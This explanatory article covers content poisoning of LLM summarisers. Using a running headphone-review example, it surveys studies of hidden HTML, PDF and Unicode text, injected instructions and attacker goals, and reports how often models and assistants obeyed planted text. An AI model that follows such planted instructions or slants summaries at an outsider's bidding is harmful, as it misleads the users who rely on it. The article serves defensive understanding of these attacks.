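# How imperceptible edits to source content steer the summaries written by LLM applications

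## How a summarising application reads its sources

In content poisoning, an attacker alters a text so that it still looks harmless to people but makes an application give a response the attacker chose. These applications run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large amounts of text how to continue the text they receive. Companies use the applications to summarise source content, which is material that strangers have written, such as product reviews, web pages, emails and scientific papers. Many people who rely on a summary never open the sources, so an attacker who can alter a source without arousing suspicion can change what those people believe about a product or a paper.

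Soon after the first such applications appeared, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) warned in *Not what you've signed up for* that LLMs had become a layer between users and information, and that outsiders could make this layer produce "arbitrarily wrong summaries" of documents, emails or search results. One of their tests used Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could summarise the page a user had open. Text on that page affected the model even when the user could not see it. They named the technique indirect prompt injection. Prompt injection means placing text in a model's input that makes it do the attacker's task instead of the user's. In the indirect kind, the attacker leaves the text where the application will pick it up. *Human-Imperceptible Retrieval Poisoning Attacks in LLM-Powered Applications* (Zhang, Go and colleagues, 2024) made invisibility to people the defining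 condition, requiring the altered document to be "identical to the original in human perception".

Content poisoning resembles two older problems, fake reviews and poisoned training data. An ordinary fake review states a falsehood in plain words, so it misleads a human reader as much as a model, and a model that summarises it faithfully is working as intended. Fortune (2023) mentioned reports that such reviews make up between 15% and 40% of reviews on Amazon. Under content poisoning, a person who reads the altered review gets no false impression from it, but the summary is wrong. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) covers poisoned training data, where the attacker tampers with the examples a model learns from, for instance by relabelling a harmful request as harmless. This damage affects every application that uses the model. Content poisoning does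 not change the model, and its effect lasts only as long as the altered text remains among the sources.

### From posted review to displayed summary

A review analyser is an application that reads many reviews of one item and writes a summary or an overall verdict, such as "recommended" or "not recommended". Suppose a shop uses one on 100 reviews of a model of headphones. Sixty buyers report that the hinge cracked within a few months. The other forty praise the sound and do not mention the hinge. A faithful summary would include both the good sound and the fragile hinge, and the verdict would be "not recommended".

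A buyer types each review into a form, the shop stores it, and a shopper's browser turns the stored file into a visible page. The shopper sees a star rating and a few sentences about the hinge, but the file can also contain formatting codes, link addresses and invisible elements.

The application's first component, the parser, extracts text from the file rather than from the image on the screen, so its output can include words that no shopper has seen. Zhang and colleagues found places to hide such words in PDF, HTML and Markdown (a simple format for web text). How much this matters for the headphones depends on where the analyser gets its reviews. Plain text from a shop's own database has fewer places to hide words than the whole web pages that a browser assistant processes.

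Next, a splitter may cut the text into chunks, either at a fixed length with some overlap or at section marks. Small collections do not need splitting. *OpinioRAG* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2025) compares several review datasets, and in a large one for products the average item has 322 reviews and about 15,600 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of a word). At that rate, the 100 headphone reviews come to roughly 5,000 tokens, which a current model can take in one go. Hotel reviews are longer, at about 16,800 tokens per 100 in another of the datasets, and the hotels in Nayeem and Rafiei's own collection average 1,500 reviews and 207,000 tokens each. With that much text, reasons to split include cost and the risk that the model overlooks a detail in the middle. The shopper does not see the splitting, which may leave the model with a sentence but not the one that qualified it.

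The application then selects which parts of the sources to pass to the model. Nayeem and Rafiei's system, OpinioRAG, splits reviews into sentences, scores each for relevance to a query, and passes only the K highest-scoring ones to the model. Suppose the headphone analyser runs a query about durability and keeps 20 sentences from a full set of perhaps 330, going by the average for product reviews. An altered sentence has no effect unless it is selected, but if it is, it has far more weight as one of 20 sentences than as one of 330. When Zhang and colleagues tested their hidden text on ChatChat, an open-source question-answering application, 26 of 30 insertions reached the model. In the other four cases, the insertion itself disrupted retrieval of the relevant passage.

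The application then fills in a prompt template, a fixed text with gaps for the selected content. For the headphones, the template might contain an instruction to write a balanced summary, the 20 sentences, and a final question about whether a shopper should buy them. Many developers start from ready-made templates, such as those in LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building LLM applications. The model receives the completed template as its prompt and gets no other information about these headphones.

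The model writes a two- or three-sentence summary, which the shop displays above the reviews. Shoppers can open individual reviews, but they cannot see the prompt or which 20 sentences went into it.

Products now in use add steps to this outline. Amazon shows an AI-generated paragraph headed "Customers say" on many product pages. The paragraph draws only on review text from verified purchases and mentions an opinion only if several customers share it. Google's documentation page for Google Maps developers, *AI-powered review summaries*, describes a similar feature for places such as restaurants. Developers who use it must show the label "Summarized with Gemini" and a link to the underlying reviews.

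Apple has published the most detailed account, which describes the App Store review summaries introduced in iOS 18.4. Its system first filters out spam, profanity and fraud. One model then restates each review as a set of single-topic statements, and a second assigns topics to them. A selection step favours popular topics and keeps the chosen statements consistent with the app's overall rating. A third model then writes a paragraph of 100 to 300 characters, without receiving the exact wording of any review. An attacker would have to corrupt the restatement of a review and then get the resulting false statement selected. This ought to be harder than steering a single model that is given the full reviews, but Apple has not shown that it is. Its human raters scored sample summaries for safety, groundedness, composition and helpfulness, none of which concerns hostile reviews.

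### Instructions and data in one string

The prompt for the headphone summary contains both the developer's instructions and the reviewers' sentences. A person would tell them apart by asking who wrote what, but the model has much less information to distinguish them.

The language model first splits the prompt into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each token with an embedding, a long list of numbers. Its layers then update each embedding with a weighted mix of information from the tokens before it. From the result, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The application picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the summary is complete.

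Nothing in this procedure records where a token came from. The word "recommend" has the same embedding in the shop's instruction as in a review. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) points out that a conventional model therefore has to infer from context whether to carry out a piece of text or merely process it. Developers put markers around the reviews or add a warning. These measures are useful, but according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) they are not a hard boundary, because they are just more text in the same window. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON*, a preprint from October 2026, still describes current models this way.

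Databases once had a comparable weakness, called SQL injection. An attacker could type a command into a web form and the database would run it. Programmers fixed this by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that it cannot interpret the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that LLMs have no equivalent separation, because "there is only ever 'next token'". He expects that developers can reduce the risk but may never remove it.

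*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) measures how well models make this distinction, using 9,160 test items that each contain a task, some data and an unrelated question with a one-word answer. In one item, the task is to judge the sentiment of a text about a disappointing product launch, and the unrelated question is what a group of crows is called. If the question is in the text and "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the question instead of treating it as part of the text. The separation score is the percentage of items in which a model leaves the question unanswered when it appears in the data, counting only items in which the model answers it when it appears in the instructions. Nine models scored between 13.3% and 73.2%. A carefully chosen prompt raised GPT-4's score from 20.8% to 95.3%, though it still answered hundreds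 of questions it should have ignored. GPT-4 had also helped generate the test items, which may have inflated its score. All nine models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The more durable finding is that larger models did not separate instructions from data better than smaller models in the same family, and often did worse.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, claim that no amount of training can close the gap completely. Suppose an observer sees one of the model's internal representations and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely. The lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 when the two kinds of text produce the same distribution of representations and 1 when the distributions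 do not overlap. At a TV of 0.9, the best possible guess is still wrong 5% of the time. The input embeddings are certain to overlap, because instructions and reviews share words such as "the" and "should". Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that representations also overlap in the deeper layers, where the model has already mixed in context. Their theorem rules out a guarantee of complete separation but does not estimate how often attacks succeed. It also does not cover designs that enforce separation by construction, such as separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text. The ASIDE design partly does this by rotating the embeddings of data tokens so that they differ from those of instructions. On one benchmark of injected instructions, this cut the average attack success rate, the share of attempts that meet the attacker's goal, from 14.7% to 4.9%.

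A review analyser has a further problem that better separation would not solve, because its verdict is supposed to depend on the reviews. Pant and colleagues similarly concede that forbidding untrusted text any influence would rule out ordinary question answering. Even a model that never followed instructions found in a review would still have to weigh the review's wording, which an attacker can change without adding any instruction.

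### Three meanings of "imperceptible"

Researchers apply the word "imperceptible" to at least three situations. A result for one does not automatically hold for the others.

Hidden text, as Zhang, Go and colleagues use the term, does not appear on the screen. A shopper can read the altered headphone review carefully and find only the complaint about the hinge. Anyone can check for hidden text by comparing the displayed page with the parser's output.

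Unremarkable text is fully visible on the screen, but it reads like something a buyer would write, so the shopper has no reason to object. *Imperceptible Content Poisoning in LLM-Powered Applications* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a second paper from largely the same group, defines the attack by content that "appears benign to humans", a looser condition that visible text can also meet. Comparing the page with its file doesn't reveal this kind of edit, so researchers have to ask people whether they notice anything wrong.

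Unread text is visible and looks odd, perhaps a run of disconnected fragments at the end of a review, but hardly anyone reads that far. Nayeem and Rafiei cite research in which users often skimmed fewer than ten reviews. A shopper who opens ten of the 100 headphone reviews at random has a one in ten chance of opening the altered one, and a shopper who trusts the summary may open none. Shoppers may miss such text, but a moderator who reads every review would spot it at once.

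### What the attacker controls and knows

Anyone who buys the headphones can write one of the 100 reviews. A seller who recruits reviewers can write several, and can also edit the product description if the analyser includes it. Someone who writes a web page, an email or a paper controls the whole source, and the application adds only its template. Zhang, Go and colleagues tested this last case, using installation instructions and medication guides that the attacker had altered and published. Their success rates are therefore little evidence of how much a single review could affect a summary that also draws on 99 honest ones.

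Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. White-box attackers can read its weights, the numbers set by training, as anyone can when a model is openly published. This lets them calculate how close the model is to giving the output they want, called the target response, such as a summary that recommends the headphones. The usual measure is the loss, which is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to each token of the target response in turn. A low loss means the model is likely to write that response. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number in the input embeddings. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise or fall if that number changed slightly. An attacker can only swap one word for another, not change it slightly, but can still use the slopes to find swaps that will probably lower the loss, without trying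 the entire vocabulary at every position.

Black-box attackers see only the application's outputs. They can submit variants of an edit and observe the results, or prepare an edit on an open model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the real one. Many attackers need neither method. Greshake and colleagues stressed that injecting an instruction in ordinary language takes little technical skill and almost no knowledge of the model.

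The prompt is usually secret, though a standard template makes it easier to guess. Zhang, Go and colleagues generated hidden texts using one template and then tested them with a very different one. Of the texts that worked with the first template, 56.56% also worked with the second.

The other 99 reviews are normally public, so an attacker can copy them, build a replica of the headphone analyser and practise the attack on it. The replica will be inexact because the attacker does not know which sentences the real application selects, and it will go out of date as buyers post new reviews and the shop produces a new summary.

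## What attackers want the summary to say

### Goals, applied to the headphones

The most obvious goal is to reverse the verdict. The faithful verdict on the headphones is "not recommended", and their seller would gain if the summary recommended them instead. If another seller's pair had a hinge that holds, a rival would want the opposite change. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, showed that carefully written web content can make an LLM promote the attacker's products and discredit competitors'. Some sellers already try this. *What is prompt injection?*, an article on Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, reproduces text from a product page where the seller asks AI search assistants for an enthusiastic recommendation.

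Other attackers keep the verdict but change a single fact. The headphone summary could still warn about the hinge but give its warranty as five years instead of one, or send owners to a fake repair page. Zhang, Go and colleagues typically built their target responses this way, changing in the model's ordinary answer only the essential information, such as a download link. Fraudsters gain from a false link because it can lead people to malicious software. In the medication guides the researchers also used, the essential fact might be a dose. It is less clear who would gain from a wrong dose, apart from someone who wants to hurt people or discredit the guide's publisher.

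An attacker can also add something to an otherwise accurate summary. After describing the sound and the hinge correctly, the summary might advise shoppers to buy a sturdier model from another brand, with a link. This could benefit the other brand or, if the offer is fake, a fraudster. In *PIArena*, a platform for testing attacks and defences, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) included phishing links and product promotion among four attacker goals that they considered realistic. The other two are to make the application falsely report an access problem, such as an expired subscription, or a system failure. A false error message could also help the headphone seller, because it would keep the shopper from reading about the hinge in the summary.

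An attacker may need very little text to insert a recommendation. According to *A 13-word Reddit comment can trick AI search into recommending scams*, an article in Tom's Guide, researchers did this with a single short comment. They never posted it publicly, and ran the full attack in a simulation against three open-source research agents, programs that search the web and write reports. In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, one of the researchers said a supplement seller, for example, might use the method.

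A seller whose product has a fault may want the summary to omit it or play it down. The headphone summary could praise the sound and leave out the hinge, or say that "a few buyers" noticed some wear. Researchers have the same interest when a conference uses an LLM to review their papers. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) counts some attacks on paper reviews as successful if the list of weaknesses is empty, and others if it contains only complaints about the writing. Greshake and colleagues got Bing Chat to leave out an entire source, the New York Times, and warned that censors could use the technique.

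Some applications also give a rating, which an attacker can try to raise, for example from 2 to 4.5 stars out of 5 for the headphones. The text tends to become more favorable as the rating rises. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) reports that when attacks inflated the scores an LLM gave to papers, its reviews also contained more praise and less criticism. *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found that rewording a paper without changing its meaning can be enough to manipulate an LLM reviewer.

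A summary can also favor one answer to a question that the sources leave open. Suppose the sixty buyers disagree about why the hinge cracked, with some blaming the design and others admitting that they handled it roughly. A summary that gives rough handling as the cause would help the seller without misreporting how many hinges broke. Greshake and colleagues tried something similar with politics, giving Bing Chat a description of a conservative or a liberal user and telling it to agree with that user, without naming any topic. Its answers to a range of political questions then often leaned toward that user's politics. The researchers thought governments might use this to control how people see a subject. They demonstrated their attacks with examples and did not measure how often any of them worked.

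### When an attack counts as a success

Let x be the honest source content, x′ the version that the attacker has altered, and P(x′) the prompt that the application builds from it. If M is the model and t is the target response, the attack succeeds when

M(P(x′)) ≈ t

where ≈ means that the output equals the target response or means the same. Zhang, Go and colleagues use essentially this condition, and they ask only that the essential information match. The output for the honest source, M(P(x)), must not already match t, since otherwise the edit has achieved nothing.

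The requirement for ≈ depends on the attacker's goal. If the attacker wants one fixed sentence, a program can search the output for it. Liu and colleagues do this for one of their email attacks, which succeeds if the model's draft reply contains the words "yes, please". The check is repeatable and takes little compute, but it is very literal. A search for "recommended" in the headphone summary would count "not recommended" as a success and would miss "well worth buying".

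When an attacker wants to change a fact, the summary must give the false version, such as the false warranty period or link, but the wording around it can vary. The attacker may also want the rest of the summary to stay correct, which means its other facts must match those in the faithful summary. A success rate that counts only false links does not measure how often those other facts matched.

A changed tone is harder to pin down because no single word settles it. Someone has to compare the output with the summary that the honest source would have produced. One way to write the condition is

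s(M(P(x))) − s(M(P(x′))) ≥ δ

where s is a score for how seriously the summary treats the hinge, and δ is the smallest drop that counts. Suppose a judge, either a person or another model, gives the faithful summary 8 out of 10 for seriousness and the altered one 3. The attack succeeds if δ is 4 and fails if δ is 6, although the two summaries are the same in both cases. Success rates for softened summaries therefore mean little unless the researchers state their threshold and show that judges agree on the scores.

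Some attackers only want the summary to be wrong and have no particular response in mind, as in one of Greshake and colleagues' demonstrations. In that case there is no target t, and the attack succeeds if the output contradicts the source.

### Why free text gives attackers more room than a label

Suppose the headphone analyser can print only "recommended" or "not recommended". An attack then has no visible effect unless it flips the verdict. If the analyser writes three sentences instead, there are many possible summaries between the faithful one and outright praise. When sixty out of a hundred buyers report problems with the hinge, "some buyers" is literally true but suggests a much rarer problem than "most buyers". The model also chooses which points to emphasise, what to leave out and how to express doubt, and an attacker can influence each choice without making the model state anything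 false.

Models use this freedom even without an attack. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared summaries of Amazon reviews and news interviews with the originals. Most models changed the framing, for example from positive to neutral, in 14.5% to 16% of cases, and one small model did so in 34.5%. These are older models, and newer ones may be more faithful. Still, a summary that makes a product sound somewhat better or worse than its reviews is not in itself a sign of an attack.

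*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) compares how attacks affect the labels and summaries that LLMs produce from security logs. Security teams have begun to use LLMs to sort and summarise these logs, which, like reviews, contain text written by outsiders. When an intruder sends a request to a company's server, the server records it, including any text the intruder put there for an LLM to read later.

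The researchers generated 200 artificial log entries for each test condition, of which 120 recorded an intrusion attempt, such as trying out stolen passwords. They added text to the malicious entries using one of four strategies and passed each entry to gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The model had to label the entry, summarise it or recommend a response. The prompt included one of three defences or none, which made 48 conditions.

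One strategy, context manipulation, adds text that imitates the end of the log and a finished verdict. Under this attack, an unprotected model labeled 17% of the malicious entries as benign. When the model wrote summaries, the rate of explicit "benign" labels was 0.00, but Pandey and Bhujang counted 96% of the attacks as successful because the summary omitted the intrusion, softened it or concluded that no action was necessary. They point out that a monitor that searches only for the word "benign" would miss nearly all of these.

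Part of the gap between 17% and 96% comes from the scoring. A label counted only if it was "benign", while a summary could count in several ways. The scoring probably does not explain most of the gap, because the model downgraded a label without reaching "benign" in fewer than 8% of cases in every labelling condition. Including those cases would raise the 17% to 25% at most. The 0.00 is harder to interpret, because Pandey and Bhujang define that rate for labels and do not explain how they applied it to free text. The summary they print as a typical success also contains the words "classified as benign".

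On average, the four strategies corrupted 38% of unprotected summaries and changed 21% of labels. But text that claimed to come from the company's own security staff was more effective against labels, changing 68% of them and corrupting only 49% of summaries.

One of the defences also restricted the output to fixed templates, so the model could no longer choose its own wording. This cut the success rate of context manipulation on summaries from 96% to 38%, which suggests that much of the problem comes from letting the model choose its wording. The attack could still influence whether the model picked a template that treated the event as harmless. Under the same defence, context manipulation changed 16% of labels.

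These percentages do not apply to the headphone example. The experiment tested one model on artificial logs, one entry at a time, with no honest account of the same event for comparison. It is harder for a model to leave out sixty complaints about a hinge than a single complaint.

### What a reader would notice

An attack can meet the formal condition and still fail to deceive anyone. A shopper who expects a short paragraph about headphones will suspect a fault in the application if the summary consists only of one hostile sentence, an advertisement, or an error message.

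Geng and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how often this happens. On one set of summarisation tasks, with no defence, text that simply stated the attacker's task worked 92% of the time against a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The average quality of the summaries, as judged by another model, fell from 0.99 to 0.52. If the judge rated each summary as either good or bad, 44% to 52% of the outputs were good summaries that also did what the attacker wanted. Most of the others did what the attacker wanted without giving the user a proper summary. Half of the attacks called for a false access problem or a false system failure, which would naturally replace the summary, so attacks that insert a link or a promotion may lower the quality less than the average suggests.

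Readers notice a false fact only if they know the true one or look it up. Greshake and colleagues got Bing Chat to write that Albert Einstein had not won a Nobel Prize, which many people would recognise as wrong. Few shoppers, however, know how long a headphone warranty lasts. Citations do not always help. When Bing Chat wrote that the New York Times had lost its credibility, it cited an article about Twitter removing the newspaper's "verified" badge, and only a reader who opened the article would see that it did not support the claim.

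A shopper can't tell from the summary that a complaint is missing. They read that the headphones sound good, which is true, and have no reason to ask about the hinge. A low star rating beside a glowing summary might reveal the attack, but a summary that mentions "occasional" hinge trouble would not look odd beside three stars. To find the omission, the shopper would have to read the reviews that the summary was meant to save them from reading.

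Tests on shopping agents, which are LLM programs that browse and buy on a user's behalf, suggest a similar problem. In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) placed attacks in reviews, ratings and product descriptions, then recorded both whether each attack worked and whether the agent still completed the user's task. They call it "stealthy parasitism" when both happen. Attacks aimed at the user succeeded in roughly half of all runs and mostly left the task intact, so a user who checked only that the agent had finished the job would miss them. The rate is weak evidence about review analysers, because an agent takes actions and a summary does not. But as Wang and colleagues note, a shopper steered towards a product by a planted review may end up with an acceptable purchase. The shopper then has no reason to complain, and the seller who lost the sale may never learn why.

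Sellers and authors can thus choose goals that leave almost no visible trace in the summary. A fraudster's victim has to see the link to follow it, so the fraudster can only make it look ordinary. Greshake and colleagues had Bing Chat offer malicious links as suggestions for further reading. They considered this more dangerous than urging the user to click, because the chatbot's normal answers contain links of the same kind.

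## Text that people cannot see but the model reads

A parser reads text from the file, not the screen, so an attacker can write to the model in plain language without worrying how the text would look to a shopper. Whether the hidden words reach the model depends on the file format and how the developers wrote the parser.

### Hiding places by file format

HTML, the format of web pages, has the most places to hide text. Browsers never display some of the text in an HTML file, such as the page description meant for search engines, developers' comments, the contents of scripts, and the labels that screen readers speak aloud to blind users. Style rules, which tell the browser how each element should look, can hide other text by making it transparent or removing it from the layout.

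Parsers stop at different points in this process. A parser that passes the raw file to the model includes everything above. Another might take the page's text from the browser after the styles have been applied. This drops the comments and the page description but can keep transparent text, which still takes up space on the page.

A PDF is much like a list of drawing instructions that place characters at set positions in a given font, size and colour. Text extractors collect the characters and usually ignore their appearance. White type on a white page, type too small to read, and text outside the page edge or underneath a picture can all be extracted as ordinary text. The file can also contain keywords and annotations that a viewer does not show on the page. Extractors can't discard all invisible text, because scanned documents often have an invisible layer of recognised words that makes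 them searchable.

Software normally converts Markdown to HTML for display, which hides comments, link addresses and image descriptions from readers. An application that gives the model the original Markdown file also gives it all of this hidden text.

Attackers can also use the characters themselves. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character in the world's writing systems, includes invisible characters that control things such as where a line may break or which direction the text runs. It also includes many pairs of characters that look the same, such as the Latin and the Cyrillic "a". Neither kind needs formatting, so unlike text hidden in HTML or PDF, both can pass through a form that accepts only plain text. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) found that invisible and look-alike characters arrived intact in phone text messages and looked the same on Android and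 iOS.

In the headphones example, a buyer attacking through a review form can probably use only special characters, and only if the shop does not filter them out. A seller with their own website can use everything HTML allows.

### Instructions, claims and disguised characters

Hidden text can instruct the model, for example to recommend the headphones. It can also consist entirely of claims, such as reviews from a dozen invented buyers who say the hinge has lasted for years, or criticism of a rival's product. A model that refused every instruction would still be exposed to these claims, because it has to weigh what buyers report.

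An attacker who uses disguised characters may add no words. The shopper sees the same sentence as before, but some of its characters have different Unicode numbers, so the model receives different tokens. Zhang, Go and colleagues instead hid sequences of tokens that an automatic search had found.

Researchers have mostly tested hidden instructions, probably because it is easy to check whether a model obeyed one. They have studied hidden claims less, although a defence that only detects instructions would miss them.

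### A test on web pages

Verma and Yadav (2025), in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, built 282 web pages that imitated blogs, news articles, product listings, reviews and similar content. Half were clean, and the other half were copies with a hidden instruction. For each copy, the researchers randomly chose one of eight hiding places:

- the page description in a meta tag
- a comment
- a script
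- an element removed from the layout
- a transparent element
- the description of an image
- a label for screen readers
- an attribute containing the instruction in encoded form

An automated browser loaded each page and extracted the raw HTML and the visible text. The researchers gave these to two openly published models, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Google's Gemma 9B IT, and asked for a one-paragraph summary. They read the summaries of the altered pages and counted an attack as successful if the hidden instruction had influenced the summary as intended. The attacks succeeded in 41 of 140 cases (29.3%) against Llama 4 Scout and 22 of 140 (15.7%) against Gemma.

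| Hiding place | Successes, Llama 4 Scout | Successes, Gemma 9B IT |
|---|---|---|
| Meta tag | 17 | 6 |
| Comment | 12 | 7 |
| Transparent element | 10 | 9 |
| Script | 2 | 0 |
| The other four | 0 | 0 |

If the random choice had spread the hiding places evenly, each would have appeared on 17 or 18 pages, and Llama 4 Scout would have followed nearly every instruction in a meta tag. The true numbers probably differ somewhat, but the overall rate of 29% clearly averages hiding places that often worked with others that never did.

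Transparent text worked while text removed from the layout did not, even though the raw HTML contained both. This may be because the transparent text also appeared in the extracted visible text, so the model received it twice. But repetition cannot be the whole explanation, because comments appeared only in the raw HTML and still worked.

Verma and Yadav also used two automatic scores to compare the summary of each altered page with the summary of its unaltered version. ROUGE-L measures shared wording, based on the longest series of words that both summaries contain in the same order. The other score compares content even where the wording differs, using SBERT, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. On both scores, 1 means the summaries match.

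The average similarity scores are a poor measure of how often the attacks worked. ROUGE-L averaged 0.30 for Llama 4 Scout and 0.33 for Gemma, but these low scores do not establish that the attacks changed most summaries a great deal. A model can also write two quite different summaries of the same clean page, and Verma and Yadav give no score for such pairs. The SBERT averages were 0.698 and 0.695, although Llama 4 Scout obeyed nearly twice as many instructions. The breakdown by hiding place is more informative, since the scores fell furthest for meta tags and transparent text, which also did well in the manual count.

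The manual count is the best evidence in the study, but it covers instructions whose effects may be much easier to spot in a summary than a changed verdict. In the published example, a hidden instruction makes the model summarise a page of customer reviews in the voice of a pirate, which any shopper would notice. The result shows that hidden text can reach a model and affect its output, but not that an attacker could reverse the verdict on 29% of pages. The models also received the raw HTML, which many applications would strip first.

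### Instructions inside uploaded documents

In *Prompt-in-Content Attacks*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested seven commercial assistants through their ordinary web pages. They put a one-line instruction in the middle of a harmless Word document, uploaded it and asked for a summary. The line was in normal type, so the attack depends on the user not having read the document.

Each instruction was written to look like a message from the system. It was meant to make the assistant do one of four things: claim that it could not process the document, print an unrelated sentence, send the user to a website instead of summarising, or describe the document as outdated and mostly useless, however good it seemed.

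Grok 3, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi followed all four instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed two, but not the ones for the false error and the unrelated sentence. Perplexity followed only the instruction to disparage the document. Claude Sonnet 4 and ChatGPT 4o followed none of them.

The instruction to disparage the document worked on five of the seven assistants, more than any other instruction did. It is also the closest of the four to what a rival of the headphone seller would want. Assistants may recognise an attack that replaces the summary more easily than one that asks for a slanted summary, though the researchers did not test this.

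Lian and colleagues report a yes or no for each combination, not a rate. Kimi sometimes responded differently to identical tests, so another round could change some of the results. They also deliberately used simple instructions, so an assistant that ignored a line labelled as a system instruction might still obey one that read like part of the document.

### Characters that look the same

Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues did the original work on imperceptible character attacks in *Bad Characters* (2021), before LLM chatbots were in wide use. They defined an imperceptible change as one that alters how a computer stores a text but changes its appearance either not at all or too little for an average reader to notice. They described four classes of these changes.

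Invisible characters add tokens between words or split a word into pieces. Homoglyphs, characters that look alike, turn a familiar word into a rare or unknown one. Reorderings use the controls for right-to-left scripts to make the stored order of characters differ from the order on the screen. Deletions add a character followed by a backspace, both of which the model receives even though neither appears on the screen.

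Many language models of the time replaced anything outside their vocabulary with a single "unknown" token, which removed the information in the word. Swapping one letter of "paypal" for its Cyrillic lookalike made Google Translate produce the Russian word for "father". A few deletions lowered a classifier's estimate of the probability that an insult was toxic from 96.8% to 8.2%. A reader saw a request to send money to account 1234, but the French translation gave the number as 4321. Across eight models and five tasks, altering a single character could noticeably reduce performance, and altering three was enough to make most models useless.

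The account number example shows that an attacker could sometimes choose the false output, but the tests on summaries were less precise. In *Boosting Big Brother*, Boucher, Pajola and colleagues (2023) altered 500 news articles and gave them to three small summarisation models. They first altered every character, then used a search to remove changes the attack did not need. They compared the new summaries with the originals using BLEU, which scores shared short sequences of words from 0 to 1. The average was about 0.1 for the model used in the search and below 0.2 for the other two.

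The researchers tried only to make the summaries worse, not to push them towards a particular verdict. They distinguished this from a targeted attack, which might make a summary leave out a certain subject, but did not test one. A seller could in principle use disguised characters to make a warranty's exclusions hard for a model to read but still readable to customers. The seller could not do this to the complaints about the hinge, which other people wrote.

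These results are now mainly of historical interest, because current LLMs usually break an unfamiliar character into smaller units instead of replacing it with "unknown", so they can often still recover the word. Researchers have since tried the four classes on newer models. For example, *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) used them on program code given to GPT models, but this is a different task from summarising.

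Special characters can also spell out an entire instruction invisibly. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) tested this on GPT-5.2, GPT-4o-mini and three Claude models: Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Each test item was a trivia question with an invisible instruction to give a different answer. Graves encoded the instruction in two ways, varied how much information the models had about the encoding, and ran the tests with and without a tool for running code. The tests produced 8,308 answers.

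Without the tool or any hint, no model followed the invisible instruction more than 1.1% of the time. With the tool alone, the rate ranged from 0 to 11%. When the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) also contained the decoding rules, the most susceptible models followed the instruction 98% to 100% of the time. With the tool and some help, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of instructions in one of the two encodings and almost none in the other, while Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction in that second encoding.

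A headphone buyer cannot add decoding rules to the shop's prompt, and a review analyser has little reason to run code. The 1.1% figure is therefore the relevant one for such an application, although it comes from trivia questions rather than summaries. An assistant that can run code and reads web pages for its user is more exposed. As Graves notes, the high rates measure what models can do when told how to decode the text, not how readily they do it unprompted.

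### Hidden text in actual use

In December 2024, The Guardian tested ChatGPT's search function on a fake product review page. According to heise online's *Hidden hints on websites can poison ChatGPT Search*, the newspaper asked ChatGPT about a camera rated on the page. When the page included hidden instructions to rate the camera only positively, ChatGPT did so despite negative reviews on the page. The Star (2025) adds that, according to The Guardian, the hidden content could also be a large amount of text about a product's benefits and need not include instructions.

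The Guardian's test is close to the headphone example, but the attacker controlled the whole source rather than one review among 100. The same was true in the tests by Verma and Yadav and by Lian and colleagues. The Guardian's test was also a demonstration, so it doesn't measure how often the attack succeeds.

The security company Tenable (2025) later built a website that recognised a search service's bot and gave it a page with an injected prompt, while giving other visitors a harmless page. Someone who inspected the harmless page and its file would find nothing hidden there. Tenable listed no fix when it published its advisory. In another later test, ChatGPT 4o ignored all four instructions that Lian and colleagues put into uploaded documents. Neither test settles whether The Guardian's camera page would still work, because Tenable used a different method of delivery and Lian and colleagues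 did not test search.

Some researchers have also hidden text in their papers. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden prompts in 17 preprints, which are papers posted online before formal review. The researchers had used white or very small type to ask AI reviewers for a favourable report.

In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) studied several systems that use LLMs to review papers, including tests with deliberately manipulated submissions, and concluded that automated reviewers remain vulnerable to manipulation. This supports the concern about hidden prompts but does not show whether any prompt in the preprints changed a decision. That would depend on whether a reviewer used an LLM, how the LLM read the file, and how much weight the conference gave to the review.

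Microsoft (2026) found a commercial practice that resembles hidden text but works through a link. Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's AI assistant with a request already filled in. The request is for a summary of the page, but it also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 distinct prompts of this kind in links from email traffic, placed by 31 companies in fields including health, finance and legal services. All were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Website owners can easily add such a button with freely available software.

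Microsoft uses the term AI recommendation poisoning for cases where a company puts an instruction to the assistant in a link, rather than editing the page that the assistant summarises. The instruction reaches the assistant as if the user had typed it, so separating the user's instructions from source content would not stop it. The summary may be accurate, because the target is the assistant's memory, which stores facts and preferences for later conversations. The harm comes when the user asks for a recommendation weeks later. Users can see the text in the link address or in the assistant's input box if they look, so it is not strictly invisible.

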